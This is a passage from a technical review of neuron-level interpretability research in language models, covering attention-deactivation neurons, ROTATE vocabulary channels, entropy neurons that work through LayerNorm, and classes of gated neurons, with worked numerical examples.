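Large norms are also typical of universal neurons, which fire on the same inputs in separately trained copies of a model. In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) ablated neurons in five copies of GPT-2 small. Setting the universal neurons, about 5% of the total, to zero changed the predictions substantially, while setting all the others to zero reportedly changed them very little. If so, GPT-2 small works almost normally without about 95% of its MLP neurons, which would be remarkable and needs independent confirmation.

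Even if the result holds up, the ablation experiment by Nandan and colleagues doesn't validate the roles read from output weights. They chose neurons by their activations, and the ablations did by far the most damage in the first layer, whereas prediction and suppression neurons are concentrated near the end of the network.

### Neurons that switch attention heads off

Another role that Gurnee and colleagues read from the weights also involves the start-of-text token. At each position, an attention head gives the current and earlier tokens attention weights that add up to 1, and outputs the weighted average of the vectors it takes from them. Many heads often put nearly all their attention weight on the start token. In GPT-2 medium, the vector that the median head takes from the start token is 19.4 times shorter than the average for other tokens. A head that puts 90% of its attention weight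 there therefore transmits very little, because the other tokens together get only 10%.

A neuron can push a head into this state. The head compares a query vector, computed from the residual stream at the current position, with a key vector for each available token, and a larger dot product means more attention. If a neuron adds its output weights to the stream, the query changes by $\mathbf{W}_Q\mathbf{w}_{\text{out}}$ for each unit of activation, ignoring LayerNorm. The effect on the start token's dot product is

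$$h = \mathbf{k}_{\text{start}}\cdot(\mathbf{W}_Q\mathbf{w}_{\text{out}}),$$

where $\mathbf{k}_{\text{start}}$ is the start token's key. Gurnee and colleagues use $h$ as a score, after scaling the output weights to length 1. A high positive score suggests that the neuron switches the head off, and a strongly negative one suggests that it switches the head on.

The score $h$ leaves out the neuron's effect on the other tokens' attention scores. Suppose a head divides its attention equally between the start token and one other. If a neuron raises the start token's attention score by 2, the start token's share grows from 50% to 88%. If the neuron raises both tokens' attention scores by 2, the shares stay at 50%, although $h$ is the same in both cases.

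GPT-2 medium has about 18 million pairs of a neuron and a later head, so some high scores would occur by chance. To see how high, Gurnee and colleagues calculated the same score for random vectors of length 1. A score well outside the random range is unlikely to be a coincidence if a neuron's output weights would otherwise be equally likely to point in any direction. But trained weights may share common directions for other reasons, so the comparison can't establish that the neuron's purpose is to control the head.

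The researchers therefore also ran a causal check on neuron 3594 in layer 4, which has the highest score in its layer for head 0 in layer 5. They removed the neuron's contribution from that head's input, without changing the inputs to the rest of the model, and measured the effect at random positions in the second half of each text. When the neuron had been active, removing its contribution made the head pay less attention to the start token and produce a larger output, as expected from the score.

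Five more examples come from later layers, three of which involve the same head. These six pairs show that the mechanism exists, but they were selected, so they can't be used to estimate an error rate for the whole class. Estimating that rate would require ablating a random sample of high-scoring pairs to find false alarms, and a sample of low-scoring pairs to find neurons that the score misses.

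A high score also doesn't exclude another role. For OLMo-7B, Gerstner and Schütze scaled both vectors to length 1, so the score is a cosine and can be compared between heads. Only four neurons without a vocabulary-based label met the cut-off of 0.71, while many other high-scoring neurons were partition neurons. One partition neuron in layer 29 qualified as a deactivation neuron for four heads in layer 30. Its effect on the vocabulary may be its main function, a side effect of writing a vector that those heads read, or something in between.

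### Splitting a neuron into vocabulary channels

Most neurons have no such label, possibly because they combine several roles. If a neuron promotes several unrelated sets of tokens and suppresses others, the overall distribution of its effects across tokens can look almost normal. Avrahamy and colleagues developed ROTATE to separate these roles. It searches near a neuron's weight vector for directions that each affect only a few tokens, and they call these directions vocabulary channels.

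They first checked whether high kurtosis indicates that a neuron promotes a single concept. An earlier study identified neurons in Llama-2-7B and OLMo-7B that each promote one concept, and found that ablating them impaired the models' knowledge of that concept. The median kurtosis of these neurons was higher than that of 90% of random neurons from the same layers in Llama-2-7B, and 95% in OLMo-7B. The comparison is partly circular, because these neurons are partly distinguished by a clear pattern in the tokens they affect.

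For a weight vector $\mathbf{w}$, ROTATE looks for a direction $\mathbf{v}$ that minimises

$$-\lambda\log\bigl(1 + \text{excess kurtosis of } \mathbf{v}\mathbf{U}\bigr) + 1 - \cos(\mathbf{v}, \mathbf{w}),$$

where $\mathbf{U}$ is the unembedding. The first term favours directions that affect few tokens strongly, and the rest penalises moving away from the original vector. The constant $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. After finding one channel, the method masks the tokens that stood out and searches again, up to 50 times per weight vector. It needs no text and never runs the model.

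A single label would miss part of what neuron 9005 in layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B does. When its activation is positive, as in code and formal text about plus and minus signs, it promotes words like "negative" and "positive". When its activation is negative, as in phrases like "it wasn't until 1817", it promotes "wasn't", "until" and "wait".

To test the channels, Avrahamy and colleagues sampled 100 random neurons from each of two layers in two models and had a language model describe each channel in words. For faithfulness, another prompt turned the description into 40 sentences that should activate the neuron and 40 that should not, and a channel passed if the first set produced significantly higher activations. For completeness, a language model saw a text that activated the neuron and had to pick the matching channel's description from five options. The baseline uses a sparse autoencoder to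 find the features most similar to the neuron's weights. The table gives the better of two versions:

| | Llama-3.1-8B, layer 18 | Llama-3.1-8B, layer 22 | Gemma-2-2B, layer 4 | Gemma-2-2B, layer 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness, ROTATE | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| Faithfulness, autoencoder | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| Faithfulness, random | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| Completeness, ROTATE | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
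| Completeness, autoencoder | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| Completeness, random | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

ROTATE is clearly better than the alternatives, but more than half of its channels in Gemma failed the faithfulness test. The descriptions also drew on texts that activate the channels, so the scores do not measure how well one can interpret a neuron from its weights alone. One version of the autoencoder baseline used the same two kinds of evidence, so that comparison is fair.

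Listing the tokens most similar to the neuron's weights worked much worse. Avrahamy and colleagues tried this on 20 Gemma neurons, repeatedly taking the top 50 tokens as a channel and masking them. Faithfulness was 0.10 and completeness was 4%, far below chance. This suggests that top-token lists are a poor way to interpret what a neuron reads. It doesn't undermine the direct effects that Gurnee and colleagues calculated from output weights, because the test used gate weights, which help determine when a neuron fires.

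The search could also produce a high kurtosis. A direction with a cosine of 0.9 to the neuron's vector can still have a cosine of 0.44 with a token whose vector is orthogonal to the neuron's. Random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so a modest tilt is enough to make an irrelevant token stand out. In a sample of 20 neurons, the channels' top tokens had a median rank of 122,302 out of Gemma's 256,000 tokens when ranked by the original weights, which is close to the median for random tokens. Avrahamy and colleagues conclude that the channels reveal tokens that the usual method misses. Running ROTATE on random vectors would help show how many channels come from the search.

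The search gives stable results. Across four runs on 50 neurons with different random starting points, matched channels had an average cosine of 0.9, and their sets of top tokens overlapped by 80%. But stable channels are not necessarily meaningful. The search often settled on "glitch tokens" until the researchers excluded them. These tokens rarely appeared in the training data, and their vectors have extreme lengths.

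The researchers' ablations provide less independent support than the numbers suggest. On the input side, they assigned each text to the channel best aligned with the residual stream, then removed that channel from the neuron's gate weights. The activation fell towards zero, while removing a channel assigned to other texts left it nearly unchanged. If $\mathbf{v}$ has length 1, the removal changes the gate's weighted sum from $\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x}$ to

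$$\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x} - (\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{v})(\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{x}).$$

Choosing the channel with the largest $\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{x}$ therefore favours a large drop, whether or not the channel represents a concept.

The researchers inserted a neuron's output weights into the model in place of a token's vector and had the model put the result into words. Because output vectors are much shorter than token vectors, they had to enlarge them several hundredfold. Removing a channel reduced the frequency of its tokens by 87 to 90%, while removing a different channel raised it by 14 to 24% on average, with large variation. The test shows that the channels carry separable content, but not how much each one affects the model's predictions on ordinary text.

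Avrahamy and colleagues combined ROTATE's channel descriptions into one description for each of 150 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, then had a language model judge whether that description or a competing one better explained an activation. On moderately strong activations, the judge preferred ROTATE's description in 63 to 69% of comparisons with an elaborate method based on the texts that activate a neuron most strongly. ROTATE also did better on moderate activations than a simpler method that combines such texts with lists of top tokens, though the two nearly tied on the strongest activations. The weights seem most useful for describing behaviour that the most extreme examples leave out. ROTATE finds only directions that line up with tokens, so it can't describe neurons that track position in the text or adjust the model's confidence.

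## Entropy neurons, which have large weights and almost no direct effect

A neuron can adjust a model's confidence even if its output weights don't line up with any token. Gurnee and colleagues found an entropy neuron in the last layer of GPT-2 medium, with one of the largest weight norms in the model. Its effects on the logits vary less from token to token than those of any other neuron. Activating it therefore barely changes any token's logit relative to the others, so it seems to do nothing.

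That conclusion comes from direct logit attribution, a standard method that multiplies a component's output by the unembedding while holding the final LayerNorm's divisor fixed. But the neuron probably has some effect, since its weights stayed large despite weight decay. That effect can't come through a later layer, because the neuron is in the last one.

### How a neuron changes confidence through LayerNorm

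The final LayerNorm's divisor is proportional to the length of the residual stream after centring, so a longer stream means smaller logits.

Suppose the unembedding ignores one direction of the stream completely. The stream has length 5, none of it in the ignored direction, and the logits of two tokens differ by 2. A neuron now adds a vector of length 8.66 in the ignored direction. The two vectors are at right angles, so the new length is

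$$\sqrt{5^2 + 8.66^2} = 10.$$

LayerNorm divides by twice as much as before, and the gap between the logits falls from 2 to 1. If these are the only two tokens in the vocabulary, the probability of the likelier one is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\text{gap}}},$$

which falls from 0.88 to 0.73. The same token is still on top, but the model is less sure of it. Direct logit attribution puts the neuron's effect at zero, because the unembedding ignores the vector and the method keeps the old divisor.

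Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is. It is zero when one token is certain and highest when all tokens are equally likely. In the example, it rises from 0.37 to 0.58. Entropy neurons are named for their effect on entropy, though some researchers call them confidence neurons.

The weights also have to be large because adding a vector at right angles to the stream barely lengthens it. A vector of length 1 lengthens a stream of length 10 by only 0.5%. To have a larger effect on the length, a neuron needs either a long output vector or a stream that already points partly in the ignored direction.

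To test the idea, Gurnee and colleagues fixed the neuron's activation at various values and did the same for 20 random neurons from the last two layers for comparison. At higher values, LayerNorm's divisor became much larger and the entropy rose, while the rank of the correct token hardly changed. They also found a neuron one layer earlier whose output weights point in nearly the opposite direction (cosine -0.886). Raising that neuron's activation lowered the entropy.

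You can't tell from a neuron's weights alone which of the two effects it has. In the example, once the stream has its extra 8.66 in the ignored direction, a second neuron that adds -8.66 returns the length to 5 and restores the model's confidence. Alone, it would have lengthened the stream just as the first neuron did. This may be why Gurnee and colleagues sometimes saw entropy fall when they raised the entropy neuron's activation. They also cautioned that forcing an activation to a chosen value doesn't show that the model uses the neuron this way on ordinary text.

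### Total and direct effects

Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, measured the effect at natural activation levels. They searched the last layer of GPT-2 Small for neurons with a large norm and a low score on

$$\text{LogitVar} = \operatorname{Var}_t\bigl[\cos(\mathbf{w}_{\text{out}}, \mathbf{u}_t)\bigr],$$

where $\mathbf{u}_t$ is the unembedding vector of token $t$. This is the variance of the same list of cosines whose skew and kurtosis pick out prediction and suppression neurons. They chose six neurons this way and compared them with 100 random ones.

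For each neuron they replaced the activation with its average and recorded the absolute change in the model's loss, averaged over 25,600 tokens of web text. They did this twice. In the first run LayerNorm computed its divisor afresh, which gives the neuron's total effect (TE). In the second they froze the divisor at its original value, which gives the direct effect (DE). The quantity

$$1 - \frac{\text{DE}}{\text{TE}}$$

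then indicates how much of the effect depends on LayerNorm.

In the two-token example, suppose the more likely token is correct and the neuron's average output is zero. Ablating the neuron raises the gap from 1 to 2 and lowers the loss from 0.31 to 0.13, so the total effect is 0.19. With the divisor frozen, the gap stays at 1, so the direct effect is zero and the score is 1. The score isn't a true percentage, because a neuron's direct effect and its effect through the divisor can oppose each other, and the direct effect can then exceed the total.

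Total and direct effects did not differ significantly for the random neurons, but they differed substantially for the entropy neurons, where the direct effect was in some cases only a small fraction of the total. Direct logit attribution is therefore reasonably accurate for most single neurons in this layer but badly wrong for these six.

### Directions that the unembedding ignores

The mechanism depends on directions that have almost no influence on the logits. It is surprising that a trained model has any, because GPT-2 Small has to encode 50,257 tokens in a stream with only 768 dimensions. If the token vectors were spread evenly over those dimensions, every direction would affect the logits about equally, and no neuron could have an unusually low LogitVar.

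Stolfo and colleagues looked for such directions with a singular value decomposition of the unembedding. The decomposition gives 768 perpendicular directions in the stream, each with a singular value, the factor by which the matrix stretches a vector in that direction. The values drop sharply near the 755th direction and are close to zero after that. They call the space spanned by these last directions the effective null space, because the matrix shrinks vectors in it nearly to zero, rather than exactly to zero as in a true null space.

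All six entropy neurons write almost exclusively into this space. To measure this, the researchers projected each neuron's output weights onto the last $k$ directions, collected in the matrix $\mathbf{V}_0$, and computed

$$\rho = \frac{\lVert \mathbf{V}_0^{\top}\mathbf{w}_{\text{out}} \rVert}{\lVert \mathbf{w}_{\text{out}} \rVert}.$$

The value of $\rho$ is 1 for a vector that lies wholly in the null space and 0 for one at right angles to it. With $k = 12$, a random vector in 768 dimensions would score about 0.125. In GPT-2 Small's last layer, the neurons with the highest $\rho$ were also those whose effects depended most on LayerNorm.

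The same relationship appeared in LLaMA2 7B, GPT-2 Medium, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and two Pythia models. LLaMA's RMSNorm also divides by a measure of the stream's length, so the mechanism is the same. Normalization accounted for about 80% of the entropy neurons' effect in GPT-2 Small, LLaMA2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30 to 40% in Pythia and Gemma.

Dropout, which randomly sets activations to zero during training, may partly explain the null space. Stolfo and colleagues compared two versions of Pythia 160M that differed only in whether training applied dropout to the residual stream. The version with dropout had lower singular values, especially among the smallest ten or so. Stolfo and colleagues suggest that dropout encourages redundancy, which leaves some directions unused. The comparison supports a link between dropout and the null space, but they did not test whether a larger null space leads to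 more entropy neurons.

### What the neurons do on real text

Lower confidence raises the loss when the model is right and reduces it when the model is wrong. In the two-token example, halving the gap raises the loss by 0.19 if the more likely token is correct and reduces it by 0.81 if it isn't. The neuron therefore reduces the average loss only if the more likely token is wrong more than about 19% of the time.

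One of the strongest entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small, neuron 2378 in the last layer, follows this pattern. Stolfo and colleagues capped its activation at its average value. The loss then fell slightly on tokens the model had predicted correctly and rose on tokens where it had been confidently wrong. In one text, the model confidently but wrongly predicted that "otherapy" would follow "Mes", and the neuron's activity reduced the resulting spike in the loss.

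Neuron 2378 is especially active when text repeats itself. In one experiment, the model received passages of 100 tokens twice in a row. The second time, the model can copy from the first and becomes very confident. Holding the neuron at its average activation from the first pass made the model even more confident, reducing entropy by up to 70%. For short repeats that occur naturally in web text, the reduction was up to 20%.

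Induction heads help activate the neuron. These are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and promote whatever followed it. When Stolfo and colleagues forced the most important of these heads to attend only to the start of the text, the neuron's activation dropped substantially. The neuron's output weights don't show this dependence on repetition.

The same paper describes a second way of regulating confidence. Token frequency neurons act on the logits directly, raising or lowering each one in proportion to the logarithm of the token's frequency. When a model's confidence is low, its predictions tend to approach the overall token frequencies, and these neurons move the predictions closer to those frequencies or further away.

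A neuron's weights can be visible to direct logit attribution and still be easy to misread. Activating neuron 417 in the last layer of Pythia 410M moves predictions closer to the overall token frequencies, although the neuron promotes rare tokens and suppresses common ones, which one would expect to move predictions further away. Stolfo and colleagues conclude that the model, on average, overpredicts common tokens relative to their frequency, and that the neuron corrects this. Its effect depends on what is already in the residual stream, as with the pair of neurons that write in opposite directions.

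### GPT-2 without LayerNorm

If entropy neurons work through LayerNorm's divisor, they should stop working in a model without it. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, built such models from GPT-2. They replaced the divisor with a constant, one LayerNorm at a time, and fine-tuned the model after each replacement. This leaves only LayerNorm's linear steps.

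Fine-tuning changes a model in other ways too, so as a control they also fine-tuned the original model for the same number of steps with LayerNorm left in place. On held-out web text, GPT-2 Medium had a loss of 2.76 without LayerNorm and 2.74 in the control. The model without LayerNorm therefore still works as a language model, and a difference between it and the control is unlikely to be caused by general damage.

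The researchers ranked the last layer's neurons by their norm divided by LogitVar. The same three neurons came first in all three versions of GPT-2 Medium. They then replaced each of these neurons' activations with its average. In the original model, ablating all three this way lowered the entropy by more than 3% and changed the loss by only 0.1%. Both effects were smaller in the control, and neither entropy nor loss changed measurably in the version without LayerNorm.

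| | Original | Control, LayerNorm kept | LayerNorm removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large norm and low LogitVar (Medium) | yes | yes | yes |
| Effect of ablating the three neurons (Medium) | clear | weaker | none |
| Average error of direct logit attribution for attention heads (Small) | 49% | 58% | 0% |

Fine-tuning alone weakened the neurons, so without the control, a comparison with the original model would have exaggerated the effect of removing LayerNorm. Baroni and colleagues noticed that the null space had become slightly smaller in both fine-tuned versions, which may explain the weakening.

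Removing LayerNorm is almost guaranteed mathematically to eliminate the effect. With a constant divisor, a last-layer neuron can affect the logits only through its output weights times the unembedding, and for these neurons that product is nearly zero. Surprisingly, the neurons in the model without LayerNorm still have large weight norms and still write mostly into the null space. Anyone classifying them by their weights would therefore call them entropy neurons, although they no longer affect entropy.

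The models without LayerNorm were also overconfident. In GPT-2 Medium, the average entropy fell from 2.86 to 2.53. Losing the entropy neurons explains only part of the change in behaviour. When the researchers ablated the top three entropy neurons in the control version of GPT-2 Small, its entropy matched that of the version without LayerNorm, but the two versions' losses still differed by about 2%.

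Baroni and colleagues report that ablating the top three neurons in GPT-2 XL moved the original model's confidence in the opposite direction from the smaller models. Their ranking doesn't separate neurons that raise entropy from neurons that lower it, so the top three in GPT-2 XL may include some that lower it.

### How wrong is direct logit attribution?

Baroni and colleagues used the same models to measure the error in direct logit attribution for attention heads, which researchers often study with this method. For every head in GPT-2 Small, they subtracted the head's output from the final residual stream, let LayerNorm recompute its divisor, and recorded the change in the correct token's logit. They call this change the direct effect because it excludes any influence through later layers. Unlike Stolfo and colleagues' direct effect, it includes the effect of the change in the divisor.

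On average, direct logit attribution missed this value by 49% of its typical size. The error was 58% in the control, but the confidence intervals overlap widely (30 to 66% and 39 to 75%), so fine-tuning may not have made the method less accurate. Without LayerNorm, the two calculations are algebraically identical, so the error is zero.

In the earlier example, the stream has length 10 and a component of 5 along the direction that determines the gap between the two logits. If one attention head supplied 3 of that 5, direct logit attribution assigns it 0.6 of the gap of 1. Removing the head actually reduces the gap by 0.55, to 0.45. The error arises because the removal also shortens the stream to 8.89, so LayerNorm shrinks the remaining 2 by less than before.

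A head writes much more into the stream than a typical neuron does, so removing it changes the divisor more. This may help explain why the error was 49% even though the results for random neurons were good. Another possible reason is that Stolfo and colleagues measured the loss, while Baroni and colleagues measured the logit of one token. Part of the error in that logit may be a shift shared by all tokens, which would leave the probabilities unchanged.

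Attribution patching, another shortcut, estimates the result of activation patching without a separate run for each component. It multiplies the difference between a component's activations on two prompts by the gradient, the rate at which the output changes with that activation. Some researchers had blamed LayerNorm for the method's errors. Baroni and colleagues compared the estimates with real patching on 480 prompts in which GPT-2 Small has to work out which of two people receives something. Without LayerNorm, the estimates were no more accurate than in the control. Other nonlinear steps, such as those in the attention heads, probably cause the errors, at least on this task.

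### Finding entropy neurons from their weights

Direct logit attribution fails for entropy neurons, but the product of the output weights and the unembedding is still informative. Near-zero effects combined with a large norm or a high $\rho$ suggest an entropy neuron, though someone who ignores LayerNorm could mistake it for an idle one. All of these measures come from the weights, and in GPT-2 Small, ablation confirms the role of the neurons they identify.

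Selecting neurons by LogitVar alone has also worked in newer research. In *INTRYGUE*, Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues (2026) studied three models answering questions from a supplied passage. When they ablated the 30 last-layer neurons with the lowest LogitVar, the entropy of the answers fell consistently. Ablating 50 random neurons from the same layer hardly changed it. This shows that the group affects confidence, but not that each neuron in it does, because the 30 lowest-ranked neurons can be selected even if the model has fewer than 30 entropy neurons.

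The norm is a less dependable sign. Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025), in *Context Copying Modulation*, found that the neurons in Llama-3-8B with low LogitVar and high $\rho$ had smaller norms than other neurons in the layer, the reverse of the pattern in GPT-2, and they stopped using the norm as a criterion. The difference is possibly because Llama's neurons are gated, so rescaling can change the norm of their output weights without changing what the neurons do. LogitVar and $\rho$ don't depend on that norm.

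They do depend on judgement in other ways. Tighidet and colleagues treated 40 directions as GPT-2 Small's null space, whereas Stolfo and colleagues treated 12 as the null space. With 40, a random vector scores about 0.23 on $\rho$.

Tighidet and colleagues also claim that the neurons they selected suppress copying from the prompt. They gave models a false statement such as "Paris is the capital of Italy", followed by the start of the same sentence, and checked whether the model repeated the falsehood. Ablating the neurons changed the source of the answer (the prompt, the model's own knowledge or neither) in 0.1 to 1% of cases, depending on the model. In GPT-2, Phi-1.5 and Llama-3-8B, it did so more often than ablating at least 98% of random sets of the same size. On prompts where Llama-3-8B had originally given neither answer, it switched to copying 6.2% of the time, compared with 0.2% for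 random sets.

These switches are hard to attribute to the entropy mechanism. The researchers always took the model's most likely token, and the mechanism can't change which token that is because it divides every logit by the same number. At least in Llama-3-8B, where the final normalisation adds no constant, the switches must come from the neurons' small direct effects. The result may be real, but it concerns an effect that is considered negligible in entropy neurons.

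Writing into the null space doesn't guarantee an effect on entropy either. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) examines sparse autoencoder features that line up with the null space. Ablating some of them shifted entropy far more than ablating random features did, but ablating others had a negligible effect. Those others may add little to the stream's length, or they may serve another purpose.

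The weights are an even weaker guide to whether a neuron's role has changed. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) examines why models differ in confidence before and after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. It selects the quarter of last-layer neurons with the largest norms, takes the 10 with the lowest LogitVar among them, and concludes that entropy neurons can't explain the difference. Similar weights before and after would not be enough to establish this, because post-training could change when the neurons fire without altering their output weights. In GPT-2, the same weight pattern remained even when the neurons had completely lost their function.

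## Gated neurons sorted by the angle between what they read and write

A neuron's output weights don't show when it fires, so one can also compare them with its input weights. If the output vector points the same way as the input vector, the neuron adds more of whatever it detected. If they point in opposite directions, it removes some of it. Gerstner and Schütze used this comparison to sort every neuron in 12 language models, including those that get no label from their output weights alone.

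### Two reading vectors and one writing vector

GPT-2's neurons read the residual stream with a single vector. The gated neurons of OLMo, Llama, Gemma and many other recent models read it with two. A gated neuron adds

$$\mathrm{Swish}(\mathbf{w}_{\text{gate}}\cdot\mathbf{x})\,(\mathbf{w}_{\text{in}}\cdot\mathbf{x})\;\mathbf{w}_{\text{out}}$$

to the stream, where $\mathbf{x}$ is the stream after normalisation. The first dot product is the gate and the second is the linear input. The function applied to the gate is

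$$\mathrm{Swish}(z) = \frac{z}{1+e^{-z}},$$

which is close to $z$ for large positive numbers and close to zero for large negative ones. In between it dips below zero, to about -0.28 at $z = -1.28$. Gemma uses GELU instead, which has a similar but shallower dip.

With a gate of 3 and a linear input of 2, the activation is 5.7. If the linear input is -2, the activation is -5.7 and the neuron subtracts its output vector. If the gate is -3 and the linear input is 2, the activation is only -0.28. So the gate mostly controls whether the neuron acts, and the linear input controls how much it writes and with which sign. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports that large activations mostly come with a positive gate, and that their linear inputs are positive about as often as negative.

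### Six classes from two cosines

Gerstner and Schütze classify each neuron by the cosine between its input and output vectors and the cosine between its gate and output vectors. Reversing both $\mathbf{w}_{\text{in}}$ and $\mathbf{w}_{\text{out}}$ doesn't change what the neuron does, but it flips the sign of the second cosine only, so they ignore that sign. They treat a cosine as clearly different from zero if its absolute value is above 0.5. The last column below gives the share of OLMo-7B's neurons in each class, calculated from their counts.

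| Class | Input and output | Gate and output (size) | Share in OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | above 0.5 | above 0.5 | 0.1% |
| Conditional enrichment | above 0.5 | below 0.5 | 34.7% |
| Depletion | below -0.5 | above 0.5 | 0.2% |
| Conditional depletion | below -0.5 | below 0.5 | 3.5% |
| Proportional change | between | above 0.5 | 6.8% |
| Orthogonal output | between | below 0.5 | 54.6% |

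Suppose one direction in the stream stands for the prediction "review" and another for "a verb comes next". An enrichment neuron detects "review" and writes more of it, while a depletion neuron detects "review" and writes its opposite. In a conditional neuron, the gate reads a different direction, such as the one for verbs. When a verb is likely, a conditional enrichment neuron strengthens the signal along the "review" direction, whether positive or negative, and a conditional depletion neuron weakens it. A proportional change neuron has its gate and output along "review", but its linear input reads the verb direction, so it writes "review" when a verb is likely and the opposite when it isn't. An orthogonal output neuron writes in a direction that neither its gate nor its linear input reads.

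The threshold of 0.5 is far above what chance would typically produce. OLMo-7B's residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, and two random vectors in that space typically have a cosine of about $1/\sqrt{4096} \approx 0.016$ in magnitude, which is 32 times smaller than the threshold.

But 0.5 is also far from a perfect match. At that cosine the angle is 60 degrees, and only a quarter of the output vector's squared length lies along the direction the neuron reads. Gerstner and Schütze call the cutoff "relatively permissive" and admit that the line between conditional and unconditional classes is somewhat arbitrary. One of their examples, a neuron that promotes "these" in contexts that call for "these days", has a cosine of -0.4992 between gate and output, so it counts as conditional depletion. A difference of 0.0008 would have made it plain depletion.

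The cutoff also makes "orthogonal output" a misleading name. A neuron with a cosine of 0.45 belongs to that class, although 0.45 is 29 times the typical random value. When Gerstner and Schütze plotted individual neurons, they found no cluster around zero. Many "orthogonal" neurons belonged to clusters centred above or below zero, so they also partly strengthen or weaken what they read.

The third cosine, between the two reading vectors, doesn't affect a neuron's class. If the gate and input vectors are at right angles and the output vector lies halfway between them, both cosines with the output are 0.71 and the neuron counts as enrichment. Gerstner and Schütze call such neurons "atypical", but they make up 236 of the 260 enrichment neurons in OLMo-7B, and enrichment neurons with all three vectors along one line are rare.

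### Enrichment early, depletion late

In all 12 models (0.5 to 9 billion parameters), the median cosine between input and output vectors is positive in the early layers and negative at the end. In Llama-3.2-3B, a quarter of all neurons write to a direction they read, by the 0.5 criterion, and up to half do in layers 7 to 11. More than 80% of these neurons are conditional enrichment neurons. Late layers have fewer neurons that write to a direction they read, and those are often depletion or proportional change neurons.

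The models differ in the details. In Yi-6B, 68% of the neurons in the first layer are conditional enrichment neurons. The class then almost disappears, before making up around 25% of neurons in layers 11 to 17. OLMo-1B has an unusually large group of conditional depletion neurons, which peaks at 17% of neurons in layer 9 of 16.

Gerstner and Schütze suggest that enrichment neurons help a model recall facts by adding related concepts, for instance by reading "Ireland" and writing "Dublin". A cosine well below 1 fits this idea, because the output is then similar to the input without copying it. They also suggest that the depletion neurons in the last layers remove information the model doesn't need for the next token. They left the ablations that would test these ideas for later work.

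Their main case studies can't fill the gap. They considered only prediction and suppression neurons in the last four layers of OLMo-7B and picked one per class, mostly those with the clearest effects on the vocabulary. They acknowledge that this could look like cherry-picking. Conditional enrichment neurons are mostly in much earlier layers, which the researchers checked only briefly. In one such check, they found that neuron 6517 in layer 4 fires on "Ireland" and that its gate vector picks out words related to Ireland.

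In some case studies, the class predicts behaviour well. Neuron 4737 in layer 28 is an enrichment neuron whose three vectors all point towards "review". It activates most strongly just before a review is likely to begin, such as after the description of an e-book, and it then makes "review" more likely.

### A depletion neuron that reinforces

A class can also mispredict what a neuron does, even when the cosines are perfect. Take a direction $\mathbf{u}$ of length 1 and a neuron whose gate and input vectors both equal $\mathbf{u}$ and whose output vector is $-\mathbf{u}$. This is a textbook depletion neuron. If the stream contains an amount $t$ of $\mathbf{u}$, the neuron writes

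$$-t\,\mathrm{Swish}(t)\,\mathbf{u} = -\frac{t^2}{1+e^{-t}}\,\mathbf{u}.$$

The factor in front of $\mathbf{u}$ is never positive, so the neuron always pushes towards $-\mathbf{u}$:

| Amount of $\mathbf{u}$ in the stream | Amount written | Amount written if the gate used ReLU | Effect with Swish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | -3.52 | -4 | depletes |
| 0.5 | -0.16 | -0.25 | depletes |
| -0.5 | -0.09 | 0 | reinforces |
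| -2 | -0.48 | 0 | reinforces |
| -5 | -0.17 | 0 | reinforces |

When the stream contains a negative amount of $\mathbf{u}$, the neuron makes it more negative. With a ReLU gate it would do nothing in those cases, so the reversal comes entirely from Swish's dip below zero. Someone who thinks of Swish as a slightly smoothed ReLU would miss it.

Neuron 9634 in OLMo-7B's last layer resembles this example. Its gate and input vectors both point away from the token "again" and its output vector points towards it, up to the sign reversal that changes nothing. The cosines are 0.72 between gate and input, -0.72 between gate and output, and -0.85 between input and output. So $\mathbf{u}$ is "minus again", and the neuron should reinforce "again" when that token is already somewhat likely.

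Gerstner and Schütze (2026) recorded what the neuron does on about 20 million tokens of text, using *GLUScope*, a tool for inspecting gated neurons. They grouped the results by the four possible sign combinations of the gate and linear input. Both were negative on 17.3% of tokens, and the strongest activations in this case often occurred where "again" was the correct or a plausible next word, for instance after "once". The neuron then makes "again" more likely, as the calculation predicts.

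These activations are no larger than 1.58, while the neuron's overall extremes are 3.48 and -5.12, so listing only the strongest activations would have missed the neuron's most interpretable behaviour. The activations are still much larger than those in the table, because the linear input can be large even when the gate is slightly negative. Swish never goes below -0.28, so an activation of 1.58 requires a linear input with a magnitude of at least 5.7. An ungated GELU neuron has no linear input to multiply its negative values, so its activation never falls below -0.17.

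The weights are also a poor guide to the most common sign combination. The gate and linear input vectors are only 44 degrees apart, so streams pointing in random directions would give them opposite signs about 24% of the time (44/180). In real text, the gate was positive and the linear input negative on 67.7% of tokens. Real streams evidently don't point in random directions, and probably share a component that pushes the two readings toward opposite signs. On tokens with this combination, the neuron makes "again" less likely, and when the activation is strong, the next word is typically an adverb such as "meanwhile" or "instead". Gerstner and Schütze found no obvious pattern in the remaining two combinations, which cover about 15% of tokens.

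### Do the negative values matter to the model?

In *Negative pre-activations differentiate syntax*, Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025) used ablation to test whether models depend on these negative values. In Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen3 8B, they set negative gate values to zero, but only in the neurons whose gate values on real text had the least bell-shaped distribution.

Doing this to 2% of the neurons in each layer doubled the perplexity of Llama and Mistral, and doing it to 5% doubled Qwen's. The same change to randomly chosen neurons did far less damage. To match the effect of 1% of the selected neurons, Kong and colleagues had to change about 20% of the neurons with the most bell-shaped distributions in Qwen, 35% in Llama and 50% in Mistral.

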